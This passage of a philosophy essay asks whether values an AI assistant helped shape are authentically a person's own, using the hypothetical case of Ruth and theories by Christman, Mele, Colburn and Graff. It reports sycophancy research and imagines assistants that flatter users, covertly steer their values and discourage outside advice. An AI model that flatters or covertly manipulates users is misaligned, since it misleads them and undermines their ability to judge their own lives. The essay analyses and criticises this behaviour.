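The second system might also be sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied the effects of an AI affirming a person's actions or her view of herself. They point out that it can do this while contradicting her. If she writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and it answers that she did what was right for her, it disagrees with her but probably tells her what she hoped to hear.

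The researchers ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the main character to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either affirmed the character's actions or agreed with the Reddit users, and answered questions from the character's point of view. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on a 1-to-7 scale.

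| Rating | Reading about a conflict | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on their judgements of the conflict hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes towards AI.

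These experiments compared two AIs with each other, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the sycophantic AI making people surer of themselves and how much from the other making them doubt. In the reading experiment, the second AI took the opposite side, so both responses were close to verdicts. The two-point difference suggests that a verdict can have a large effect whichever side it takes. For the live conversations, the researchers deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts. They measured whether people thought they had behaved well, which is a very different question from whether someone would disown a value that she has organised her life around.

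Even so, the results give Ruth a reason to be careful about how she asks for help. If she tells a sycophantic system that she has finally become herself, it will probably agree. If she says she is afraid that flattery has changed her, it might agree with that too, or reassure her that her growth is real. She would probably find such reassurance very helpful, but it would make her comfortable with the value whatever its history, so her comfort would be poor evidence that the value was hers.

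She could check by starting two conversations and presenting one view in the first and the opposite view in the second. If the system supported both views, she could disregard its opinion and still use the facts it had found in the transcripts.

### A therapist, a friend and a religious adviser

People also offer one another stories about their values. A psychoanalyst may trace Ruth's wish for independence to her childhood, a friend who never liked Ruth's mother may call it an escape, and a priest may see it as a failure to honour her parents. Any of them could persuade her to accept or disown her new value, but we don't conclude from this that people should reflect only in private. Huang and colleagues found that people use chatbots alongside therapists, friends and religious communities, and sometimes in place of them.

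It isn't clear that an AI agrees more readily than a friend. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models excused the poster 51% of the time on average. But the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, so the people answering had no friendship to protect. Ruth's best friend might have agreed with her complaints as often as the first assistant did.

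Ruth can allow for a friend's bias more easily, though. She has known for years that this friend dislikes her mother, and the priest's church publishes its doctrine. She has no comparable knowledge of what the second system's training favoured. Different companies' systems may also share faults because, as Koralus points out, models that learned from the same data can be very highly correlated. A second AI may therefore give her a less independent opinion than a second friend would.

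Koralus also notices that personalisation makes influence harder for a community to detect. A congregation hears the same sermon and can argue about it afterwards. But thousands of people could each privately ask an AI about their families and receive versions of the same story, tailored to their own details, without anyone noticing the similarity.

Unlike the others, a therapist has a professional duty to the patient. Buijsman and colleagues write that mental health professionals should help people who struggle to speak up for themselves recover their autonomy, and that chatbots don't reproduce this relationship. They cite users of the companion chatbot Replika who had become so dependent that they could no longer go for a walk without it. A therapist's patient also has a week between sessions to find out what she still believes, while Ruth, with a chatbot on her phone, would have to set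 aside that time away from it herself.

The AI has some advantages over a friend, since it can read all 150 conversations, which no friend would do, and it won't miss Ruth if she moves abroad. But its only information about her mother is what Ruth typed, while a friend may have shared a Sunday meal with them. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI was significantly less likely than the non-sycophantic one to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. A better helper might suggest that Ruth ask her mother what she remembers about the past year.

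## When the same system shaped both the value and the reflection

Ruth's mother would be a useful witness partly because her memories of the year don't come from the assistant, whereas many of the things Ruth relies on may. Suppose that in version B Ruth goes for a long walk and thinks about the past year without help from any AI. She may still judge her family ties by a rule she picked up from the first assistant, such as that adults shouldn't need to see their parents every week. She may remember the quarrels best because she typed them out and the assistant kept bringing them up. And she may think of this as the year she stopped looking after everyone else, which was how the assistant described it in March.

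There is then something circular about using her reflection to find out whether the value is hers:

1. The assistant led Ruth to value independence over closeness to her family.
2. When she reflects on that value, she relies on her standards, her memories and her story of her own life.
3. The assistant shaped these too, so that she is now as likely to accept the value if it isn't hers as if it is.
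4. Her acceptance is evidence that the value is hers only if she would be less likely to accept it if it weren't.
5. So her acceptance is no evidence that the value is hers.

The argument shows only that her accepting the value can't settle whether it is foreign to her. Premise 3 is the one to doubt. It is a stronger claim than that the value and the reflection have the same source, which is true of almost everyone's values. Ruth's parents gave her both her attachment to Sunday lunch and the conscience that troubles her when she misses it. If a shared source were enough to discredit her reflection, hardly anyone could vouch for the values they grew up with. But parents often also give a child the means to criticise those values. Ruth's parents taught her to be honest, and her honesty may be why she admits that the Sundays had become dull.

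Premise 3 is also unlikely to be exactly true. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Ruth would accept the value if it were hers and a 90% chance if it weren't. We would then learn almost as little from her acceptance as she learned about her complaints from the assistant's agreement. But there would be a 5% chance that she would reject the value if it were hers and a 10% chance if it weren't, so a rejection would double the odds that the value isn't hers. We can learn something even from a heavily influenced person's reflection, mostly when it goes against the influence.

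For Christman, though, the outcome of the imagined reflection determines whether a value is authentic, rather than just providing evidence of it. If we imagine Ruth reflecting with the mind the assistant left her, the assistant has helped to determine what counts as her own. Christman asks only for piecemeal reflection, in which a person examines one trait at a time and never has to step outside her whole self. This is realistic, but it means she judges each trait from the rest of her outlook. Weimer describes how a manipulator could exploit this by leaving his victim's powers of self-criticism intact and making the new values so central that she usually starts from them when she evaluates the rest of her life. Ruth, for example, might often consider whether a friendship supports her independence but hardly ever question whether being so independent is good for her.

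### Conditioning that survives disclosure

On Robert Young's account, we would tell Ruth how the assistant worked and see whether she still identified with the value. Christman needed a further condition because, as he objected in *Autonomy and Personal History*, fierce conditioning can survive such a disclosure.

The conditioning can be mild. Suppose Ruth once asked the assistant whether her feelings about her family were really her own, and it replied that what matters is whether a feeling is right for her now, not where it came from. She liked this answer and has repeated it to friends. When she later learns that training rewarded the assistant for agreeing with her, it makes no difference to her, because the assistant has taught her to discount facts about where her feelings came from. Her view is also respectable and close to Frankfurt's, so we can't treat it as a symptom of manipulation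 just because she holds it.

Christman's remedy is to require that nothing distort the reflection. In 2005, he excluded factors that "effectively prevent normal self-awareness", and said this prevents a regress. Like the 1991 version, this condition doesn't require Ruth to endorse her way of reflecting, so there is no further endorsement to check. Whether a drug is clouding her thoughts doesn't depend on what she thinks of the drug.

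This stops the regress only if we can recognise a distorting factor. Christman's 2005 wording requires such a factor to "guarantee" a particular result, but not all of his examples do. A drug that prevents settled concentration would more likely make the result erratic. Some people raise questions even when their education severely limits their opportunities to do so. Christman evidently wants to exclude more factors than "guarantee" covers, and he says the condition will need refining because everyone's self-reflection is systematically distorted. The 2009 formula that Quante quotes drops the word "guarantee" but doesn't explain what else makes a factor distorting.

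### From seven times in ten to once

An invented example shows how much depends on that word. Suppose Ruth reflects on her independence under ten conditions, including her mother's birthday, the day after a family argument and a visit from an old friend, each time with an adequate history of the past year in front of her. In the first case, she has the standards, memories and life story she would have had if the assistant had given her the new value but left the rest of her outlook alone, and she disowns the value under seven of the ten conditions. In the second case, she reflects as she actually is after the year and disowns the value only once, when her father is in hospital.

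The assistant hasn't guaranteed anything, since Ruth still disowns the value at her father's bedside. But if the rule is that a value fails when she would disown it under most conditions, this one fails in the first exercise and passes in the second. Under a stricter rule, where a value fails if she would ever disown it, it fails both times. But hardly any value could pass that rule, because few people are at peace with all their commitments on every bad day.

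On a strict reading of "guarantee", nothing distorted Ruth's reflection in the second exercise, and the value is hers. An assistant would distort her reflection if it brought the seven down to zero, but not if it brought it down to one. A developer could satisfy the condition by leaving users a small chance of changing their minds. A hypnotist whose suggestions hold nine times out of ten could also satisfy it, even though Christman introduced the condition largely because of hypnotists.

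We could instead exclude any factor that changes the result under a large share of the conditions, say four or more out of ten. This rule would exclude the assistant, which changed six, but it would also exclude much that improves reflection. Suppose Ruth's mother tells her that she and Ruth's father have wanted their Sundays to themselves for years. If guilt was behind most of Ruth's doubts, this news could also bring the seven down to one, and nobody would call a true and relevant fact a distortion. Learning the history of one's value, which Christman's test requires, can change the result just as much. The rule would also miss small influences that add up. If three features of the assistant each changed the result under two conditions, none would reach the threshold, although together they would account for all six changes.

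The size of a change therefore doesn't tell us whether it is a distortion, and someone has to decide which changes are distortions. If Ruth decides, she will use the standards that are in question. She may say that the assistant helped her think more clearly, but then we would need to know whether that judgement is distorted. This is the regress Christman wanted to prevent, except that it now concerns the reflection instead of the desire. If an outsider decides, the regress stops, but the outsider needs an account of good reflection that doesn't come from Ruth.

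Christman's phrase "normal self-awareness" may not supply one. We could compare Ruth's reflection with the way people ordinarily think about their lives, but if enough people come to think about their families with the help of similar assistants, reflection like Ruth's will be normal in that sense.

It seems better to start from what reflection requires, such as being able to raise questions, notice evidence and take alternatives seriously. Christman's example of a restrictive education fits this standard well. The standard also implies that the mother's remark improves Ruth's reflection and that an assistant that made her forget the good Sundays impairs it, even if both change the same six results. An outsider can apply this standard without deciding how often a daughter should visit her parents. Applying it still takes judgement about what counts as evidence, but it leaves the choice of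 values to Ruth.

### Judging a change by where it ends

AI designers face the same problem when they use a person's later approval to decide whether a system changed her acceptably. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to the common practice of treating human preferences as fixed targets for an AI system to satisfy, because interacting with the system changes those preferences. They want designers to govern how these changes unfold. They represent a period of use as a trajectory, a step-by-step record that includes the state of the world, the user's preferences and beliefs, and the AI's actions. Under their proposal, the system may try to improve the user's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints.

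One of the constraints, reflective endorsement, requires a quantity D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) to stay within a set tolerance. Here τ is the trajectory and θ<sub>T</sub> stands for the user's preferences at the end of it. D is high if, judging by those final preferences, she would rather have had some readily available alternative.

Suppose Ruth rates two ways the year could end, staying near her parents or leaving, on a scale from 0 to 10. At the start of the year she gives staying 8 and leaving 3, and by the end she gives staying 4 and leaving 9. She leaves. By her starting preferences, she lost 5 points, but by her final preferences she lost nothing, so the constraint is fully satisfied. If the assistant had changed her less, so that she finally rated staying at 7 and leaving at 6, she would have had some regret and D would have been higher. A system therefore meets the constraint more easily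 the more thoroughly it changes someone to favour what happened to her.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their results depend on when the evaluation takes place, and mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer window. That would help if the window included a time before the system had much influence. Another of their constraints limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If the conversations were the same, this limit would restrain the assistants in versions A and C equally. It could forbid a large change that came from good arguments and permit a small one that came from flattery.

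A constraint on beliefs, which requires that a system not increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences, handles version B better. In that version, Ruth took the assistant's agreement as much stronger evidence than it was. An assistant that regularly had this effect would violate the constraint whether or not Ruth approves of her new life. But Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to factual error, not to moral disagreement. The assistant could make Ruth adopt a new standard for family life, or a flattering story in which every detail is true, without adding any factual error.

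### Changing how she reflects

Some repairs keep Ruth's reaction as the deciding factor and try to make her reflection depend less on the assistant.

Christman's requirement that the reflection take place under a variety of conditions removes the effects of a bad mood or an awkward setting, but it does little about anything Ruth takes with her from one setting to the next. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilos too low, averaging ten readings won't correct the error. The conditions would also have to differ in what she remembers and in the standards she uses.

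Time away from the assistant can change both. Much of its influence may have depended on repetition, and the effect of a single persuasive conversation mostly fades within months. If Ruth stops using it for half a year, begins to remember the good Sundays again and still prefers independence, her acceptance counts for more than it did before. But she may spend that half-year abroad, with new friends who all left home at eighteen. Her new life would then help sustain the value. That isn't improper, since people often grow into a decision after making it, but it means a value can last for reasons unrelated to whether it was hers at the beginning. Spending the half-year at her parents' house wouldn't be neutral either.

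An independent helper can ask questions that the first assistant never asked. This helps most with things Ruth can check, such as the pleasant visits she described in the first month and then stopped mentioning. It helps less if the problem is that she now thinks pleasant visits don't count for much. The helper can point out that she used to disagree, but it can't prove that her earlier view was right.

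Ruth's earlier outlook is the best evidence of what the assistant may have changed. But if a change counted as authentic only when it fit a person's earlier outlook, nobody could authentically change their mind about anything important, even for good reasons, as Ruth did in version A. Her earlier outlook also has a history, which includes the guilt that kept her from taking the job.

It makes more sense to consult the earlier Ruth about how she changed than about the result. She would presumably have welcomed good arguments on both sides, but she wouldn't have accepted a year of automatic agreement that she mistook for advice. This comes close to Christman's 1991 question of whether she would have resisted the process. But we take her point of view from before the assistant influenced her, whereas by the sixth month it might already have weakened her resistance. The method can fail, because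 people sometimes come to appreciate an influence only by going through it, as a reluctant patient may with therapy.

In version A, the repairs should change Ruth's judgment of the value very little, because she can write down the arguments that persuaded her and examine them anywhere, with anyone. In version B, the repairs could have a large effect, because the assistant's approval provided much of the value's support, and that approval stops when the conversations do. If she went from disowning the value under one condition to disowning it under six, we would have good reason to think that the assistant had been suppressing her doubts. If she still disowned it under only one, the value would look much more like her own.

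In version C, the result depends on what the developer did. If the assistant only gave Ruth the arguments from version A, those arguments will pass the same checks, although she may be angry about the plan. But a developer who wanted to loosen family ties might also have built the assistant to discourage outside advice. Ruth would then be least inclined to seek a second opinion when she most needed one.

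### Judging the influence

All these repairs still rely on Ruth's reaction. The alternative is to judge the influence itself, so that her contentment with the result cannot excuse it.

Mele's 1995 theory counts a value as compelled, and so not authentic, if the influence bypassed a person's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her practically unable to shed the value. As Weimer explains, "practically unable" means that her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions in which she could give it up, and that those conditions won't arise on their own. Mele makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, and another if she has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support identifying with the value. Those attitudes don't count if someone implanted them in the same way and she can't shed them either.

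That last restriction deals directly with the circularity, since a standard implanted along with a value can't be used to justify it. Mele can also distinguish the psychological twins even if neither would care where her values came from, because he looks at their histories, not their reactions. But Weimer notes that Frankfurt, discussing free action and responsibility, seems to deny that there is any difference between such twins to explain. His denial is easier to accept if we picture the twin with the implanted mind after forty contented years than on the morning after the operation.

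Mele's theory suits implanted values better than values formed through flattery. In version B, Ruth used her capacities. She thought about her complaints, asked for what she took to be a second opinion and drew conclusions from it. The assistant misled her but didn't obviously bypass her capacities, and with some effort she could probably still give the value up. Mele's conditions therefore give no reason to call the value inauthentic, although she might disown it if she learned how she came by it. Mele offers the two conditions as sufficient for compulsion, so a value could be compelled without meeting them, but Ruth's case would need a different explanation.

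Weimer adds a useful requirement to Mele's theory, that a person must keep control of a value after acquiring it. This includes being able to recognise evidence that she should reconsider the value. Weimer imagines Martin Luther, on the evening before he defended his reforms at the Diet of Worms, receiving reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had invented the biblical passages Luther relied on. If Luther were too committed to take in the evidence, we would begin to doubt that his firmness was autonomous.

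Someone could test Ruth in a similar way by showing her that the assistant agreed with nearly all her complaints, fair or not. If she reviews the complaints, drops half of them and finds that the rest still give her reason to leave, she has responded to the evidence, and her continued acceptance counts for something. If she says that origins don't matter and refuses to look, an observer can tell that her reflection is failing without deciding whether she should move abroad.

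### Influence that has to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) proposes a more general rule. He thinks autonomy is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and that a person isn't deciding for herself if covert influence produced her commitments. He calls an influence covert if it has to be hidden from her, because it would no longer explain her commitment if she could see it.

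Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream in the interval, and each probably thinks she wants it because it is delicious. If she learns about the frames, she may still want it, but Colburn argues that the explanation for her desire must then change. Either she has other reasons for eating ice cream, or the desire becomes a craving that she repudiates. He doesn't object to causes that merely happen to go unnoticed, because people form most of their preferences, including the wish to eat when hungry, without thinking about how.

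The rule fits version B well. The assistant's agreement moved Ruth because she took it for an independent opinion. If she had known that the assistant would agree with almost anybody, most of its influence would have disappeared, so the influence was covert. Some flattery works even when people recognize it, though, as when a customer enjoys a salesman's compliment without believing it. Colburn's rule doesn't exclude such flattery. He presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is enough.

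Version C is harder. Ruth might have stopped listening if she had known about the developer's plan, so in one sense the plan had to stay hidden. But her refusal to listen wouldn't make a sound argument worse. It seems fairer to ask whether the argument would have convinced her if she had heard it out while knowing about the plan. If so, the developer had to hide the plan to get her attention, but not to convince her.

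The rule can also handle reasons that come from the same source as the value. After learning about the sycophancy, Ruth may offer a new reason for preferring independence, and the assistant may have given her that reason too. We can then ask whether the reason would still have persuaded her if she had seen how the assistant led her to it. This could take several rounds, but it isn't a regress of endorsements, because each answer depends on how the influence worked, not on whether Ruth approves of it. The drawback is that the answers are counterfactual, and Ruth's own guesses about them aren't very reliable.

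### Influence and reasons

A third approach is to consider whether the influence left a person able to respond to good reasons. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, develops it for social media, where algorithms choose what each user sees to hold her attention and get her to click on advertisements. On his view, an autonomous person can act for reasons that actually count in favour of what she does. He imagines going to a dentist because he believes she can relieve his pain, when she bribed her way through dental school. His belief motivates him to go but doesn't give him a good reason to.

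Ruth made much the same mistake in version B. She took the assistant's agreement as a reason to think her complaints were fair, when it was hardly any reason. It doesn't matter that nobody intended this. Graff argues that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that is hard to find in a company whose algorithm learned for itself what works. He prefers to treat such cases as a kind of negligence. People who expose others to asbestos do wrong even if nobody can tell whom it made ill. Similarly, a company does wrong if it predictably and avoidably puts its users' autonomy at risk. The developer in version B might therefore be at fault even if Ruth's value is her own.

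Graff also requires that the reasons a person acts on cohere with her wider commitments and plans. This condition is open to the circularity argument, because if the assistant changed Ruth's commitments along with her plans, her application for the job abroad coheres with all of them.

Responsiveness to reasons may also bring back the circularity, depending on what makes a reason good, which Graff leaves open. On some theories, a person has good reason to do what she would want to do after rational deliberation. But the assistant may have shaped how Ruth would deliberate. On other theories, some things are worth caring about whatever she would conclude. This avoids the circularity, but someone has to judge whether she has good reason to put her independence first.

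Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, accepts an objective standard. He treats authenticity as secondary and bases autonomy on a person's capacity to track and pursue what genuinely matters. He argues that this needn't conflict with liberal politics. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, likewise argues that autonomy depends on being responsive to reasons. Their approach is persuasive when a manipulated person can no longer see that something is harming her. It gives less guidance about Ruth, because sensible people disagree about how much a daughter in her thirties should give up to live near her parents. A narrower requirement is useful in her case, namely that she be able to respond to evidence about facts, including whether her mother really did what Ruth complained of.

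The table applies these accounts to the three versions, on the assumption that the assistant in version C used the same arguments as in version A.

| Account | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mele: did the influence bypass her capacities and leave her unable to shed the value? | No | Probably not, since it misled her | No |
| Colburn: did the influence have to stay hidden to work? | No | Yes, for the most part | No, if the arguments would have convinced her anyway |
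| Graff: did she respond to good reasons? | Yes | Not where she relied on the agreement | Yes, though the developer may have put her autonomy at risk |

When the arguments are the same, all three accounts can treat version C like version A. Christman's test can give a different result because the plan behind the value may alienate Ruth from it. If her anger at the developer leads her to disown a value she holds for good reasons, the three accounts imply that she is making a mistake about it, while Christman would leave that judgment to her.

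### When a person asks for the influence

Anyone who wants to rule out certain kinds of influence still has to answer Christman's reply that, whatever the process, a person could autonomously want it to form her choices. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, he admits that the imagined situation may have to be fantastical, but says that for such a person the process expresses self-government, however unconventionally.

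An AI assistant makes the situation less far-fetched. Suppose Ruth has wanted to leave home for ten years but keeps losing her nerve. She sets up an assistant to agree with all her complaints for a year and never mention that she asked it to. Eventually she forgets the request. The assistant's agreement influences her only because she takes it for an honest opinion, so the influence is covert while it is happening. It also gives her poor reasons for thinking her complaints are fair. Even so, it is hard to say that the resulting value is foreign to her, since she planned the process that produced it.

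Mele's theory allows for this, because bypassing that a person arranges for herself doesn't count against her. Colburn contrasts covert adaptation with character planning, in which a person deliberately reshapes her own preferences. But his planners know what they are doing, and Ruth has forgotten. He would have to either treat her original decision as the real explanation for the value or accept that she gave up some independence in carrying it out. On Graff's view, she could have had an excellent reason to arrange the influence even though the influence itself consisted of poor reasons.

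Christman's reply therefore shows that a ban on particular kinds of influence needs an exception for people who ask for them, but not that every influence is acceptable as long as the person is now glad of it. His wording requires that the wish for the influence be autonomous, so we have to know where that wish came from. If Ruth sets up the agreeable assistant before she has ever talked to one, her request is good evidence that she was carrying out her own plan. If she asks for more agreement in the eleventh month, after the assistant has told her that doubt holds her back, the request may be another product of the same influence. Accepting a company's terms of service counts as such a request only if the terms describe what the assistant will do to her values and she wants it done.

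With that exception, the accounts that judge the influence can supply what the word "guarantee" left out of Christman's condition:

An influence distorts a person's reflection if it makes her less able to notice or weigh evidence about the value and how she acquired it, unless she autonomously asked for that effect before the influence had shaped her wishes.

In the example with ten conditions, this definition requires us to look at how the assistant reduced the seven to one. If Ruth stopped disowning the value because she had come to understand her guilt, the change is an improvement, and her acceptance counts. If she stopped because she no longer remembers enjoying a single Sunday, the change is a distortion, and we would have to imagine her reflecting with those memories restored. The definition won't decide every case, because the assistant may have done both. It also doesn't settle what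 to do about a standard that Ruth knowingly adopted from the assistant, such as the rule about how often adults should see their parents. She can consider all the evidence and still apply that rule, and by this definition nothing has distorted her reflection.

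## Idealised reflection

Someone wiser than Ruth might examine her borrowed rule about how often adults should see their parents and reject it. We could therefore ask what a Ruth who knew more and reasoned better would think of the new value. Christman's test already relies on a hypothetical Ruth, because the real one has never gone through an adequate history of the past year. But it is hard to decide how far the imagined Ruth may differ from the real one.

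Reflection is idealised when we imagine a person reflecting with more information, time or rationality than she has. In version B, where the assistant agreed with every complaint, the result of the test can depend on how much we idealise. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Who reflects | What she has that the real Ruth lacks | Her reaction to the value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is | Only the time to think | She approves of it | Pass |
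| Undistorted Ruth | Memories of the good Sundays, which the assistant had crowded out | She misses the Sundays but still trusts the "second opinion", and keeps the value | Pass |
| Informed Ruth | Those memories, and the knowledge that the assistant would have agreed with almost any complaint | She feels taken in and wants to be rid of the value | Fail |
| Fully informed and rational Ruth | All of that, every other relevant fact, and faultless reasoning | She sees that life abroad would suit her and that her parents would be happier with fewer visits, and keeps the value | Pass |

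These reactions are invented, and others would fit the case just as well, but nothing in the case rules them out. The result changes twice as Ruth learns more, so we can't treat a slightly idealised Ruth as a rough guide to a highly idealised one. A person who has learned only half of what matters can be further from her final view than she was before she learned any of it.

### How much idealisation Christman accepts

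Christman can't rely on Ruth's judgment as she is, for the same reason that he can't rely on the revolutionary's before she remembers her torture. He requires that nothing distort Ruth's reflection and that it cover the value's history, so his test relies on the judgment of informed Ruth. Beyond that, he adds only a modest demand for rationality.

In a note in *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman compares his position with Richard Brandt's distinction between subjective and objective rationality. Roughly, a person is subjectively rational if she reasons well from what she believes, and objectively rational only if she also has the facts right. Christman requires only subjective rationality. Ruth could have this throughout version B, because her conclusions followed well enough from her mistaken belief that she was getting independent advice. Lawrence Haworth wanted autonomous people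 to check their ends against their other beliefs, their higher principles and the preferences they expect to have later. Christman replies that anyone who avoided manifest inconsistency throughout her outlook would pass this sort of check anyway. That may be right, but it makes his "minimal" rationality seem quite demanding.

In 2005 Christman gave a political reason for stopping there, besides his worry that an objective standard would separate autonomy from people's actual judgements. On the view of government he traces to Hobbes, the state exists to serve citizens' rational interests, which don't depend on what the citizens think. An expert could then know those interests better than the citizens do. Christman prefers a view he associates with Kant, on which political principles are valid for people only if they can embrace them as their own. He therefore calls his test "purely subjective".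 It starts from the person's own point of view and proceeds piecemeal. A fully informed and rational Ruth is hard to fit into this view, because the only way to consult her is to work out what an expert would say.

### Quante's dilemma

Even informed Ruth needs standards to judge by, and Quante finds trouble wherever they come from.

Suppose the imagined Ruth reflects by the real Ruth's standards. If the assistant changed those standards, the imagined Ruth may be as comfortable with the value as the real one is, even if an onlooker thinks she ought to be alienated from it. The onlooker can correct this result only by arguing that something distorted the reflection. Quante objects that the requirement of undistorted reflection then decides the case, and non-alienation contributes nothing to the verdict.

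Suppose instead that the standards are general. Quante expects them to include basic rules of rationality and probably some assumptions about the needs and desires that people normally have. The assistant can't have tampered with those, but they aren't Ruth's either, and her biography, which Christman's theory is meant to respect, starts to matter less. If people normally need to live near their families, the value she places on independence would fail the test, and so would the same value in a woman who had wanted to leave home since she was twelve.

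I don't think the first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for the test by itself. A thermometer reading counts only if the thermometer works, but we still need the reading to know the temperature. Likewise, the requirement of undistorted reflection can settle the cases where something has gone wrong, while non-alienation settles the rest. The serious problem is the influence that remains once every distortion is gone, because Ruth can weigh all the evidence properly and still judge it by the assistant's rule.

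Christman's own work offers material for a reply. In 2005 he wrote that a value is valid for a person only if it connects, by inference or interpretation, with things she already holds. General claims about human needs could then count against Ruth's independence only if they connected with something in her own outlook. The test would still depend on her biography, but it wouldn't exclude the assistant's influence, since the borrowed rule is now one of the things she holds. The 2009 wording handles this better because it measures the value against the commitments that organise her life over time, and the assistant has had one year out of more than thirty in which to change them.

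Christman's 2014 chapter suggests a more practical answer. It says that Kaew, the trafficked woman who became a manager, should take part in deciding whether she is autonomous. Onlookers can raise general questions in such a conversation, and she can describe her own life. Ruth could have a similar conversation, in which someone might ask where she got the rule and whether she would apply it to a friend who loved her Sundays at home. Ruth would still hold the rule while answering, though, so the conversation would make the problem easier to notice but wouldn't remove it.

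Quante's alternative still involves some imagined reflection, since he accepts that onlookers must sometimes ascribe critical self-evaluation to a person who hasn't carried it out, and says they should do so with reference to her biography. But he needs much less from imagined reflection than Christman does, because he thinks that approving of a trait and rejecting it are both compatible with autonomy. He can therefore leave open which version of Ruth to imagine, but he then says nothing about whether the value is hers.

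### When the reflection changes what it is meant to test

A woman tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering their relationship. Her case raises a problem that Christman describes as a paradox, since a person who reflects may lose the autonomy she seemed to have before she started.

A hypothetical test protects the relationship, because nobody has to hold the conversation, but reflection can still distort the verdict. The imagined woman's commitment weakens as she reflects. If it weakens far enough, she is alienated from it, and the test implies that the real woman's devotion isn't her own, even though nothing has disturbed it.

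A theory commits the conditional fallacy when it judges the actual world by what would happen in imagined circumstances, and gets the actual world wrong because the two differ. Shope (1978) named the fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in the work of Roderick Chisholm, Gilbert Harman and several others, as well as in John Rawls's definition of "good". Southwood states it clearly in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*.

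One of Southwood's examples concerns ability. G. E. Moore suggested that a person is able to do something if she would succeed in doing it if she chose to. Susan Wolf imagined someone attacked on a dark street who is too frightened even to consider screaming. She would succeed if she chose to scream, so on Moore's analysis she is able to scream. But to imagine her choosing to, we have to remove the terror that makes her unable to scream.

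Christman's test can wrongly pass a value in the same way. Imagine a man who arranges his life so that he is never alone, because he panics when he is left with his thoughts. To find out whether his sociability is his own, we imagine him reflecting on it calmly and at length. But a man who could do that would no longer panic, and he might see his sociability as a harmless taste, while the real man still uses company to avoid his thoughts. Christman could answer that the man lacks the general capacity for critical reflection and so fails on competence. That would work if he could never reflect on anything, but he may reflect well in company on every subject except this one.

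A well-known repair is to ask what the imagined person would advise the real one to do. Southwood illustrates it with a version of Watson's squash player, whom he calls Alma. If Alma tries to shake hands with an opponent who has beaten her, she will punch him in the face. A fully rational Alma would want to shake hands, but it would be a mistake for the real Alma to try. As an adviser, the rational Alma can take the real Alma's temper into account and tell her to leave the court. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* attributes a similar proposal to the philosopher David Sobel, who worried that a person's reasons might disappear if she has them only because she isn't ideal.

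If we apply the proposal to Christman's test, informed Ruth considers the real Ruth and judges whether the value, as the real Ruth holds it, has a place in the real Ruth's life. This helps with the woman at breakfast, whose reflecting self might say, "I've unsettled myself by thinking about it, but there was nothing wrong with what I felt last week." But Christman's alienation is partly a feeling of constriction, and informed Ruth can't feel constricted on someone else's behalf. She can only judge, which brings back the detached thinker Christman wanted to avoid. Southwood, who wants to use the same repair in moral theory, warns that it faces formidable difficulties there, including the suspicion that it is incoherent.

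It may be simpler to check what causes the alienation. Repeating a word often enough can make it sound like nonsense, though it is still a word, and long reflection might make a value seem foreign in the same way. Ruth could spend as long reflecting on something with an innocent history, such as her affection for an old friend. If that also begins to seem foreign, the reflection itself probably explains her reaction to her independence. If only her independence seems foreign, and only after she hears about the assistant's training, its history is more likely the cause.

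### Whether a fact settles who should reflect

There could be a fact about how each imagined Ruth would react, and all these facts could hold at once. Ruth as she is would keep the value, an informed Ruth would disown it, and a fully informed and rational Ruth would keep it again. More psychological research would make these claims more precise, but we still wouldn't know which reaction determines whether the value is hers.

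Christman's approach suggests that the answer depends on what we want the concept of autonomy for. In 2005 he based the conditions of self-knowledge on the role autonomy plays in liberal politics, where citizens need to be able to speak for their own values. The fully informed version would be more useful for working out what would be good for Ruth. Peter Railton's account, for instance, is based on what a person would want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors in reasoning.

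Informed Ruth seems the best choice for judging whether Ruth's present value is her own. The real Ruth's approval is weak evidence mainly because she doesn't know how she came to hold the value, and informed Ruth has exactly that knowledge. The further facts in the last row of the table show instead that Ruth has good reason to value independence. If she learned them, she might adopt the value afresh, on better grounds. But it would be odd to say that grounds she doesn't know make it hers already, just as it would be odd to say that a student who copied the right answer already understands the problem because she would understand it after another term of lessons.

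But the line between the two kinds of fact isn't sharp. Ruth's guilt about leaving home is part of the history of her value, and it also bears on whether leaving would be good for her, so two careful people could classify it differently. If the verdict depended on that choice, the test would have no definite result. This fits with Christman's denial that there is a settled truth about a person's values apart from her own grasp of them.

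If we add too much information, the imagined person also becomes a stranger. Someone who vividly knew what every life open to Ruth would be like might care about none of the things Ruth cares about. Her opinion could be worth having, as a wise stranger's would be, but her ease with independence would be poor evidence that the value is Ruth's own.

### Simulating Ruth's reaction

An AI company might offer to skip the reflection and predict its result. It would build a model of Ruth from her messages and answers, give the model a full history of the year, and report whether the simulated Ruth disowned the value.

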